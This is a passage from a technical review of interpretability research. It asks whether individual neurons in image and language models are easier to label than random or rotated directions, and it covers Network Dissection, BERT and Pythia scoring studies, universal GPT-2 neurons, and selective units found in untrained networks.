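Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training could make use of a rotated layer, since the equation above shows that a suitable network exists but not that training would find it. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365, froze it up to the pooling step after conv5, and retrained the layers above from random weights, once with the activations rotated and once without. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining, and rose to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. The similar results are unsurprising, since random starting weights generally have no preferred orientation and the layers above must learn from scratch either way. They still confirm that a layer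 can lose most of its nameable units and remain about as useful for classification.

The fifth of the count that remained after rotation suggests that certain concepts affect many channels at once, or affect channels with unusually large variance. If every concept belonged to exactly one channel, and the channels varied independently and equally, each concept would contribute only about 1/256 of the variance of a typical rotated unit, and few rotated units would match a concept. Both explanations can therefore be partly right, with some concepts visible from many directions and many more visible only along the neuron axes.

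### Why the 2013 images looked just as good

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images that activated each direction most. IoU lowers a unit's score for every labelled region the unit misses and for activity outside those regions, so the two tests can give different results for the same direction.

For each of five concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best detector among the original channels with the best among the rotated units. For most of the concepts, the original channel had both the higher IoU and the clearer top images. For some, such as "head", the rotated unit's top images also looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the original channel's. Someone who saw only those images would probably have called the rotated unit a head detector.

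The cluster model in the previous section predicts this pattern, so the 2013 figures and the 80% fall are compatible. Both fit the observation in *Feature Visualization* that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons.

Each rotated example in the comparison of five concepts is the best of 256 units, so the comparison has its own selection effect. It shows how well a random direction can match a particular concept when chosen this way, not how well a typical one does.

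### Why neuron axes can be special

Training lines concepts up with neurons even though the later layers can work equally well with rotated activations. The usual explanation is that the activation function gives the layer a privileged basis. The next layer's weights can undo a rotation of the layer's output, which is what the experiment rotated, but they generally could not undo a rotation just before a ReLU.

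Klindt and colleagues analyzed how a ReLU changes a layer's activations. With two neurons, the ReLU leaves the activations unchanged if both are positive and sets them to zero if both are negative. If only one is positive, the result lies on that neuron's axis, so that neuron alone carries whatever the layer passes on about the input. With three neurons, three of the eight combinations of signs leave a single neuron active. They proposed that neurons which are often active alone should be easier to interpret. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, they did find that neurons whose activity rose and fell with that of the rest of the layer had less similar top-activating images. This is only a correlation, and something else, such as a response to overall brightness, could produce both properties.

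In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) examined mathematically when two networks that solve the same task must also have matching individual neurons. They assumed that the networks' layers carry the same information up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant).

The proof for ReLUs relies on the function's bend at zero, where it changes from flat to rising. Each neuron that the next layer uses adds a bend to that layer's values wherever the neuron's input crosses zero. A linear map cannot create or remove a bend, so if the two networks match linearly both before and after the ReLU, every bend in one must appear in the other. The other network must then have a neuron whose input crosses zero in exactly the same places, which makes it the same neuron up to a rescaling.

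The theorem gives a lower limit on the share of neurons that must match:

share matched ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of neurons in the layer, and m is the fewest neurons that a network of that architecture can use there and still reach a given level of performance. A neuron counts as used if the data fall on both sides of its zero point and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. If a task requires at least 64 used neurons in a layer of 256, at least a quarter of the layer's neurons must match, and if it requires all 256, every neuron must match. A companion theorem shows that when the network is small enough and the task is hard enough, a linear match at the last layer implies matches in the earlier layers.

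Real networks never match perfectly, so Yamins and Nayebi also proved approximate versions. Their results concern whether two networks share the same axes, not whether a person could name what those axes represent.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, had already tested for shared axes in trained networks without using concept labels. They paired the neurons of two networks to maximize the average correlation between partners. When the layers differed in size, a neuron could split its match among several partners. They then applied the rotation Q^α to one network and measured the correlation again. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation should make no systematic difference to the correlation.

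The match was best with no rotation and declined gradually as α increased, in both early and late convolutional layers. This held for two copies of the same architecture trained from different starting weights, for two different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on two different image collections (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Training therefore tends to produce similar but far from identical neurons. Khosla and Williams noted that most hidden units have no recognizable meaning, so a method that needs no labels can find structure that Network Dissection would miss. But without labels, their result cannot show that the shared neurons are easy to name.

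Shared axes might exist because they help networks perform. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding them either for matching the neurons of a reference network or for avoiding a match. The networks rewarded for matching classified more accurately at every layer, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. This fits the idea that some axes work better with the activation function. However, the measure of matching depends on the layer's information as well as its axes, so rewarding a network for avoiding a match could have driven it away from useful information as well as useful axes. A cleaner test would hold the linear match constant and vary only the match between neurons.

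Brains show similar patterns. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that representational axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks, and between brains and artificial networks trained on the same sense. It also reported that these axes had practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring. The artificial networks had no built-in knowledge of the categories that matter to people, so shared axes can arise without it.

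### Batch normalization

If the neuron axes depend on the details of a network's design, changing the design might weaken them. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalization, which rescales activations during training using their mean and variance over a batch of examples, may have this effect. They trained several AlexNets on Places205 with different settings. Three ordinary runs from different random weights all reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors. The network with batch normalization was slightly more accurate, at 50.5%, but had far fewer unique detectors. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, instead led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

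The researchers suggested that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, making it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. Training would then have an effect similar to their random rotation. They presented this as an intuition, but standard batch normalization does not fully whiten the activations. Full whitening removes the correlations between channels and gives them equal variance, after which all perpendicular axes look alike statistically. Standard batch normalization only rescales each channel separately, so it acts along the neuron axes, as does the ReLU that remains in the network. One could test the explanation by applying a random rotation to the batch-normalized network. If training had already rotated its axes in this way, a further rotation should remove a much smaller share of its detectors.

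The effect may also be specific to that setting. When Zhou and colleagues compared architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors and DenseNet the second most, although both normally use batch normalization. Both networks also have many more channels in their last convolutional layers than AlexNet, which gives them more chances to cover a concept. When the researchers divided the count by the number of channels, VGG ranked highest. The comparison does not isolate batch normalization, but it shows that networks using it can have many units that match a concept.

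### What the count can miss

The 80% figure is a drop in the number of distinct labels, not in the number of units that have one. Suppose 100 of the 256 original channels pass and cover 60 concepts, while 100 rotated units pass but cover only 12. The number of unique detectors has fallen by 80%, yet just as many units match a concept. Repeated labels could plausibly account for part of the real drop, since random directions often resemble one another when a few axes carry most of the variance. Counting unique labels is a reasonable way to measure how much of the vocabulary a layer covers, but it doesn't show how often a random direction is interpretable.

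Using a single cut-off can exaggerate or understate the effect of rotation. If ten channels with different labels had an IoU of 0.045 and rotation lowered each to 0.036, the count would go from ten to zero even though the scores fell by only a fifth. If they started at 0.30 and fell to 0.05, the count would not change. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. That supports their comparisons between networks, but the size of the drop in the count under rotation may still depend on the cut-off. The individual IoU values before and after rotation would show how much the scores themselves fell.

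The vocabulary is another constraint, because a unit that responds to something outside Broden cannot get the right label, however consistent it is. Zhou and colleagues gave "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is hard to name. They also mentioned units that detect something narrower than any label. A unit for the legs of wooden stools, for example, would overlap only slightly with "chair" and might fail the cut-off. This limit may not affect both sets of axes equally. One of the random directions in 2013 seemed to pick out white dogs. The method would compare such a direction with "white" and "dog" separately, and it would score lower on both because it is more specific than either. If random directions are more likely than neurons to respond to combinations of properties, the vocabulary makes them look worse than they are.

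Larger layers also tend to score higher on this count. When Bau and colleagues tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 channels and simplified the layers above it, classification accuracy hardly changed but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few new concepts. A rotated basis always has the same number of units as the original, so layer size doesn't bias the main experiment, though it can bias comparisons between networks.

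The method also gives each unit at most one label. Suppose half of a neuron's active area falls on apples and half on sports fields, and each concept covers as many pixels as the neuron's whole active area. The neuron's IoU with each concept is 1/3, far above the cut-off, but the method counts it as a detector of only one and does not record the other match.

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues studied neurons of this kind in a late layer of Inception V3, an image classifier. One neuron responded to both apples and sports scenes. The researchers took the 100 images that activated it most, grouped those with similar activations across the whole layer, and averaged the activations in each group. This gave one direction for apples and another for sports. In a test of directions found this way, eight people had to spot the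 image that belonged to a different direction, and they always chose correctly. The test was small and had no random directions for comparison, but it illustrates a gap in the rotation experiment, which compares neurons only with random directions. The directions in this study, like Klindt and colleagues' cluster centres, came from the data.

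## Testing neurons against random directions in language models

Language models have several kinds of layer, and only some apply an activation function to each coordinate. Researchers have used the word "neuron" for the coordinates of nearly every kind, so two experiments whose results about neurons seem to conflict may have tested different axes.

### Two kinds of axes in a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. Each block of a transformer reads the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token, and adds its own output to it. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately:

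h = σ(W_in x + b_in)

output = W_out h + b_out

Here x is the residual vector after normalization, σ is the activation function, and the other symbols are learned weights. The entries of h are the MLP neurons. In GPT2-medium, x has 1,024 coordinates and h has 4,096.

The architecture doesn't give any axis of the residual stream a special role. As with word embeddings, one could rotate every residual vector and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's outputs. Normalization doesn't prevent this, because a rotation preserves a vector's length and the next weight matrix can absorb any scaling of individual coordinates. The output of an MLP goes straight into the residual stream, so its coordinates have no special role either. The MLP's neurons do have one, because the activation function is applied to each neuron separately.

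Training can still make some residual axes special. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mention in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that transformers tend to store some information along these axes. The suspected cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

### Annotating directions in BERT

Bolukbasi and colleagues had people compare neurons with random directions in BERT, a language model from 2018. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from the model's final layer. They called the vector's coordinates neurons, but these are residual-stream axes.

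The researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, a general sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each axis or random direction, they took the ten sentences from one source that activated it most. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set, without knowing whether it contained the most activating sentences or ten random ones.

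| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top exemplars of an axis | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top exemplars of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The last row gives an estimate of how often people find a theme in a random set, which the 2013 image experiment lacked. People found themes far more often in both kinds of top exemplars, but no more often for the axes than for random directions. The mix of sources doesn't explain this similarity, since weighting the four sources equally gives 78% for the axes and 79% for random directions. With so few sets, though, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points favoring either one.

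The labels also changed with the dataset. For axis 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in the question-answering dataset described events and began with a date, and those in the novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per axis across the four datasets. Someone who had only one of them could have confidently given the axis a label that didn't fit the other three.

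Bolukbasi and colleagues found some larger-scale order along the axes. They sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next. Within a single source, this happened for 23% to 30% of axis-word pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected if the groups were in random order. It happened in all four sources for 1.9% of pairs.

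The 1.7% comes from shuffling the groups, not from testing other directions, so it is the wrong baseline for a claim about axes. If the sentences that contain a given word are clustered in one part of the space, the word's frequency may change steadily along many directions. The result is good evidence that BERT's space has large-scale order, but it doesn't show whether the axes have more of that order than random directions do.

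### Scoring directions with another language model

Automatic scores can cover more units and test a label on individual tokens. Cunningham and colleagues used them to compare SAE latents with four other sets of directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The four were:

- the residual axes;
- random directions;
- principal components, which are perpendicular directions in order of how much variance they capture;
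- independent components, which are directions along which the activations look as unlike a normal distribution as possible.

They scored 150 units of each kind as follows:

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of 50,000 lines of web text, and record the unit's activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and ask it to explain what activates the unit.
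3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The SAE latents scored well above the other directions in the early layers. By layer 4 the independent components scored about as high as the latents, and in the final layer the latents had hardly any advantage. The latents' scores varied widely even within an early layer, where the first five scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Cunningham and colleagues found the residual axes no more interpretable than random directions, which agrees with the BERT result.

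An earlier write-up from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023), had reported that residual axes scored much higher than random directions, and as high as SAE latents. They scored this high because step 3 mixes top fragments with random ones. Some residual axes stay highly active throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. The label "numeric values" then separates the top fragments from the random ones, but it doesn't predict which tokens within a fragment have the highest activations.

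An invented example shows how much this can inflate a score. Suppose a direction's activations average 8 in the top fragments and 2 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. A language model predicts 10 for every token in the top fragments and 0 for every token in the others. Its predictions are useless within either group, but the correlation over all the tokens is

3 / √(3² + 2²) = 0.83

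When the write-up scored the two kinds of fragment separately, SAE latents beat every baseline on both. The residual axes do seem to have had an advantage over random directions, but it mostly concerned the kind of passage rather than the individual tokens. The later paper also mixed the fragments but found no such advantage, and the reason is less clear. One possible reason is that Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the negative activations of axes and random directions with zero.

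In the same write-up, the researchers tested whether SAE latents score higher only because of their thresholds. A random baseline should go through the same processing as the real unit, but a latent's encoder usually cuts off weak activations, while a plain direction keeps all its noise. In an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, giving random directions a similar threshold did not noticeably raise their scores on the mixed fragments. Latents without their thresholds also still scored higher than neurons and random directions.

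In this MLP layer, SAE latents and roughly the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components also scored higher than neurons. The remaining components scored no better than neurons. Some directions are therefore easier to label than neurons, but this doesn't show that neurons are as hard to label as random directions.

OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 used random directions as the starting points of a search, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI's researchers had a language model explain a random direction, adjusted the direction so that its activations fitted the explanation better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored an average of 0.718 on a mixture of top and random fragments, while neurons averaged 0.147. The gap shows how much directly optimizing the score can raise it. It doesn't measure how neurons compare with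 ordinary random directions, because the search had changed the directions it started from.

### Matching neurons across copies of a model

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied a rotation baseline to MLP neurons. They were looking for neurons that respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one GPT-2 model, they calculated its correlation with every neuron in four other models over 100 million tokens of text, and kept the best match in each model.

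The best of 98,304 candidates may correlate fairly well by luck, or because many units track the same broad property. The researchers therefore calculated an excess correlation for each neuron i:

excess(i) = average over the other models of [best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a rotated unit]

The rotated units come from multiplying each layer's activations by a square matrix of independent draws from a normal distribution. The matrix's rows are only approximately perpendicular, so this is not an exact rotation. Each row is still a random direction, and its length does not affect a correlation.

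Suppose a neuron has an exact copy in another model, in a layer whose 4,096 neurons vary independently and equally. Its best match among those neurons has a correlation of 1. The copy typically has a weight of about 1/64 in a rotated unit, so the best of 4,096 rotated units has a correlation of only about 0.06 with the original neuron. The excess is the difference between these two correlations, 0.94. If the neuron instead tracks something represented across much of the layer, many rotated units will track it too. The excess can then be small even though the neuron has a close match, which is appropriate because the test is meant to show whether the axes matter.

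In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. These percentages depend on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose one. The results still show that some MLP neurons recur in a way that random mixtures of the same neurons don't. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later applied the same cut-off at successive points in training, with a new rotation baseline at each one, which prevents a general change in the layer from being mistaken for a change in its neurons.

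The neurons above the cut-off usually had clear interpretations. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical text. But a neuron could recur across models without being easy to name, or be easy to name without recurring.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the inputs to the neurons' activation functions. Each input, w·x + b, is the activation of a direction in the residual stream plus a constant. For universal neurons, it was usually negative with occasional large positive values, as expected from a detector of something rare. For the others, it usually had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme values occur) near 3, the values for a normal distribution. A random direction that adds up many roughly independent quantities would give a similar distribution. By this measure, the inputs to most neurons in these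 models looked much like the activations of random directions. These neurons could still have had meaningful effects on the model's output, and a neuron's activation function passes on mainly the upper end of the input distribution.

### The 2026 arguments for neurons

BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M are much smaller than current models, and results from them are now mostly of historical interest. In 2026, several groups used newer models to argue that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

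Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. Their main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" and not "is" after "The parents". They estimated how much each unit affected the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the units with the largest effects, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then measured how much of the difference survived:

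faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D is the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs. It is measured with only the circuit active, with every unit fixed, or in the full model. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. The researchers also checked that fixing the circuit's units removes the preference.

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of MLP outputs. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, matching the latents of SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Neurons had the same advantage over MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models. This is stronger evidence than top exemplars, because the researchers changed the units and measured the effect on the model's answer.

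The comparisons were with SAE latents and the axes of other layers, not with a random rotation of the MLP activations. The MLP outputs partly substitute for a random rotation, since each output coordinate is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons. But the weights are learned, there are fewer output coordinates than neurons, and the outputs with the largest effects were concentrated in the last two layers. So the hundredfold difference could come partly from something other than the choice of axes.

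A rotation would isolate the axes. To a first approximation, a layer's total effect is a dot product, Δh·g, where Δh is the change in its activations between "The parent" and "The parents" and g is the rate at which the verb scores respond to each neuron. Rotating both vectors with the same matrix Q leaves the total unchanged:

(QΔh)·(Qg) = Δh·g

A rotation changes only how the effect is divided among the units. If one of the 14,336 neurons in a layer carried the entire effect, the 200 most important rotated units would carry only about 11% of it. So if neurons are natural units for the task, circuits should become much larger after a rotation. If they stayed the same size, the small circuits would reflect a property of the whole layer.

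Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Scaling the activation of a single neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. They chose this neuron because it had the largest estimated effect in its group. A fair comparison would therefore use the top-ranked unit in a randomly rotated layer, since comparing the neuron with an arbitrary random direction would make it look better than it should.

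In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata claims more broadly that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, each counted separately) have one main job. The essay also reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easily interpretable, but that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

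That contrast is good evidence that architecture affects how readable neurons are. But it compares neurons from two networks, so it doesn't test them against random or rotated axes. Better separation between kinds of image could have made random directions in the improved network easier to label too. The 90% figure needs a similar comparison, with the same analyst counting how many rotated units appear to have one main function.

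Tigges and colleagues, in the companion paper to that essay, do include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. They also argue that each token needs few neurons. In their test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as summarized in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected parts raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%.

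One can derive part of the rotation baseline for this kind of claim mathematically. A random rotation preserves an activation vector's length but makes it equally likely to point in any direction. The largest 320 of the rotated vector's 4,096 coordinates then account for about 38% of its squared length, whatever the original vector was. If the top 320 neurons account for much more than that of the original vector's squared length, activity is concentrated along the neuron axes.

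The activation function causes some of this concentration even without training. If the inputs to 4,096 ReLU neurons were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the 320 most active neurons would account for about 57% of the activation vector's squared length. Outperforming a rotation would therefore show that activity is sparse along the neuron axes, but not that training gave those neurons meanings.

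The result also varies with model size. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error in each. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Anyone trying to follow a larger model's computation would therefore have more neurons to read.

Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" for both. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

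They tested their ideas by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. Neither test replaces a neuron with a random direction, and the 1% is hard to interpret without that comparison. A random mixture of neurons might also rarely contribute two recognizable concepts at once, because it rarely contributes even one. It would be more useful to compare how often neurons and rotated units each contribute exactly one.

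A measure that needs neither labels nor example texts could help here. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compares a neuron's weights with every token in the vocabulary. The paper observes that neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens stand out sharply from the rest. Its method searches for rotations with high kurtosis to separate a neuron's meanings. Because these rotations are chosen for high kurtosis, they cannot serve as a chance baseline, but researchers could calculate the same measure for random mixtures of neurons.

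### MLP neurons and residual-stream axes

The evidence on residual-stream axes is fairly consistent. Human annotators found patterns in BERT as often for random directions as for axes, and automatic scores for Pythia-70M were also similar for the two. The main exception, axes that track the type of passage, disappears when the score depends on individual tokens. These models are small and old, but the architectural reason to expect no difference also applies to newer ones. Similar top exemplars are therefore weak evidence that a residual coordinate is a natural unit. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers doesn't change this, because it concerns the directions in which neurons write, not the coordinates of the stream.

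The case for MLP neurons is stronger. The activation function makes the architecture treat their axes differently from other directions. Some neurons also have much closer matches across GPT-2 models than rotated units do, and a few hundred neurons can control a grammatical choice in a much larger model. The BERT experiment is weak evidence against MLP neurons because it didn't test any.

It is less certain how much easier MLP neurons are to name than random directions. Gurnee and colleagues used the right baseline but measured recurrence rather than ease of naming, while Arora and colleagues measured causal effects without rotating the layer. A direct test would rotate the MLP activations of a current model and use the same labeller and scorer for the neurons and the rotated units. The labels would describe both what activates each unit and what it writes to the residual stream.

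## Looking for meaningful units in untrained image networks

Random directions and rotated bases keep the learned weights, so they don't show how much of a unit's score comes from training. To measure that, researchers score the units of an untrained network with the same architecture, using the same images and scorer.

### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most for a network's prediction. The paper compared maps for a trained network with maps for the same architecture with random weights. If a method explains what the network has learned, the two sets of maps should look very different.

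For some methods, the maps hardly changed when the researchers randomized the network. Guided Backpropagation, which traces a prediction back to the pixels and keeps only positive signals, gave nearly the same map however much of the network they randomized. Plain gradient maps did change. Maps from two further methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, could have misled anyone judging by eye. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of an Inception v3 network, but the rank correlation between the old and new maps, counting positive and negative values separately, fell to zero almost immediately. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like those from the methods whose maps hardly changed.

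Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled class labels, which breaks the link between images and classes, until the networks had memorized over 95% of the labels. The same control would be useful for testing the labels given to units, because it separates the effect of learning the classes from the effect of training in general.

The weight test needs some adjustment to work for units. A saliency map has an exact counterpart in the randomized network, but channel 12 of the randomized network doesn't correspond to channel 12 of the trained one. Researchers therefore have to compare whole layers, by counting the units that pass or comparing the distributions of scores. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized their networks gradually, starting at the output. Randomizing the layers above a unit doesn't change its activations, so a gradual test of labels has to start at the input.

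The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for the random one. An untrained baseline for unit labels similarly depends on the images used to compute it.

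### Network Dissection during training

Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they tested. The longer paper's discussion of training tasks doesn't include the number of unique detectors in this network, but the paper's training curve provides much of the missing information because it starts with an untrained network.

Zhou and colleagues scored the units in conv5 at intervals while training an AlexNet to classify the scenes in Places205. Detectors for objects and parts began to emerge at about 10,000 of the 300,000 training iterations. At 256 images per iteration, that is slightly more than one pass through the dataset. The layer therefore seems to start with few or no units that pass as object or part detectors.

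Some units matched concepts earlier in training. One began to match snowy mountains by iteration 2,446, perhaps because snow is easy to recognize by its colour. Two others detected roads before they switched to detecting cars and airplanes. But the researchers found that conv5 units did not generally detect textures or materials first and objects later.

The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. Its input contained no colour, so it couldn't distinguish red from green whatever its weights were. This is a simpler explanation than Zhou and colleagues' interpretation that units represent what the task requires.

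### Units that prefer faces

Neuroscientists have found face-selective neurons in monkeys and disagree about whether these neurons need visual experience to develop. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found similar units in 100 AlexNets with random weights.

They used greyscale pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, 200 of each, and matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position. They treated each position in a channel as a separate unit, so conv5 has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to every non-face class, with P < 0.001 on a rank-sum test (which checks whether one group of values tends to rank above another). On average, 250 conv5 units (0.58%) met this criterion, compared with 0.008% of units in the first layer.

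The researchers did not correct for testing so many units, but this can't account for the result. If activations were unrelated to the type of image, about 0.05% of the layer's units, or 22, would beat a given class by this margin, and fewer would beat all the classes.

A more serious weakness is that the criterion requires little selectivity. With 200 images per class, a unit passes each comparison once its AUROC reaches about 0.60. A "face-selective" unit could therefore respond more to a random chair than to a random face 40% of the time. Many of the units may be well above this minimum. Their average selectivity was not significantly different from that of face neurons recorded in monkeys, although a second test found a difference between the distributions.

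Several controls make the finding more convincing:

- The units responded more to whole faces than to scrambled faces, or to images that kept the local texture of a face but not its layout.
- They also preferred faces in four sets of new images, including computer-generated ones.
- Similar numbers of units passed when the researchers varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the usual value.

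These results make brightness or local texture an unlikely explanation. The units could still be responding to a rough arrangement of light and dark patches that faces share.

Baek and colleagues also found units selective for objects other than faces. Among the units for which they reconstructed a preferred image, 465 preferred faces and 772 preferred horns, but only 7 preferred hands. When they searched with ImageNet photographs, they found selective units for just 39 of the 1,000 classes. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* later continued this work on objects, using the same kind of random AlexNet.

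Training reduced the number of face-selective units, even when the training images included a class of faces. With faces included, the remaining units became more selective, and a classifier that used them became better at detecting faces. After ordinary ImageNet training, the units became less selective. Comparing the strength of each unit's preference is therefore better than only counting units, which would wrongly suggest that learning about faces destroys face detectors.

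An earlier version of the study, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), randomly permuted AlexNet's weights. If the weights come from a trained network, permuting them destroys their arrangement but keeps their exact distribution, which training has shaped. Drawing new weights, as the 2021 study did, removes the effects of learning more cleanly.

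### Units that prefer a number

*Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021) reports units that respond most to a particular number of objects. KAIST, the researchers' university, presented the work as evidence that innate abilities can arise from random wiring.

A year earlier, Zhang and Wu had used an untrained network to argue almost the opposite in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They disputed a claim that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer of an object-recognition network were number-selective. That figure came from a test with 336 images of 1 to 30 dots, with seven images for each combination of 16 numbers and three styles. The first style had dots of random sizes, the second kept the total area and density of the dots constant, and the third used varied shapes within an outline of constant area.

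An analysis of variance then tested each unit's activation for effects of number, style and their interaction (whether the effect of number differs between styles). A unit passed if only number had a significant effect (P < 0.01).

Zhang and Wu ran the same test on the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8% of the units passed. The response curves resembled those of neurons in monkeys. The share of units that passed fell rapidly in both networks as they added images. In the trained network, it fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. They concluded that the original sample had been too small and that the number-selective units were a statistical error.

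The untrained network shows that the original result was not evidence of learning, but chance alone doesn't explain these numbers. A unit whose activations were pure noise would pass about 1% of the time at any sample size, so chance can't produce either 12.8% or a fall to zero.

The requirement that style have no significant effect is a better explanation. Suppose a unit responds strongly to number and slightly to style, with the style effect adding a variance 1% as large as the variance among similar images. With 336 images, the test would miss the style effect about 84% of the time, so the unit would usually pass. With 3,840 images (80 per combination), the test would miss it less than 1% of the time, so the same unit would nearly always fail.

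The dots themselves provide a reason to expect such effects. If n equal dots have a fixed total area A, their combined outline has length

2√(πAn)

so 30 dots have about 5.5 times as much edge as one dot. A unit that responds to edges will therefore respond to number even when area is constant. If the dots keep the same average size instead, the amount of edge grows in proportion to n. The unit's activation then rises with number in both styles but at different rates, which is exactly the kind of interaction that a large sample can detect.

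Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, replaced the dots with everyday objects and used 16,000 test images. They trained networks to recognize objects, to classify number, or to do both. Their results, set beside the earlier ones, show how poorly the count tracks what a network can do:

| Source | What the network learned | Test images | Units that passed |
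|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wu | Nothing | 336 | 12.8% |
| Zhang and Wu | Objects | 336 | 9.6% |
| Zhang and Wu | Objects | 3,840 | 0% |
| Zhang and Wu | Number | 4,800 | About 60% |
| Brandes and colleagues | Objects | 16,000 | 0.39% |
| Brandes and colleagues | Number | 16,000 | 0.05% |

Among the networks Brandes and colleagues trained, the one that learned only number had the fewest number-selective units, yet it classified number far better than chance. They suggest that it represents number through patterns across many units. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Wu's paper (2020) had raised the same possibility and suggested training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads number from the whole layer. A probe measures whether the layer contains information about number, but the selectivity test is still relevant for checking the label of a single unit.

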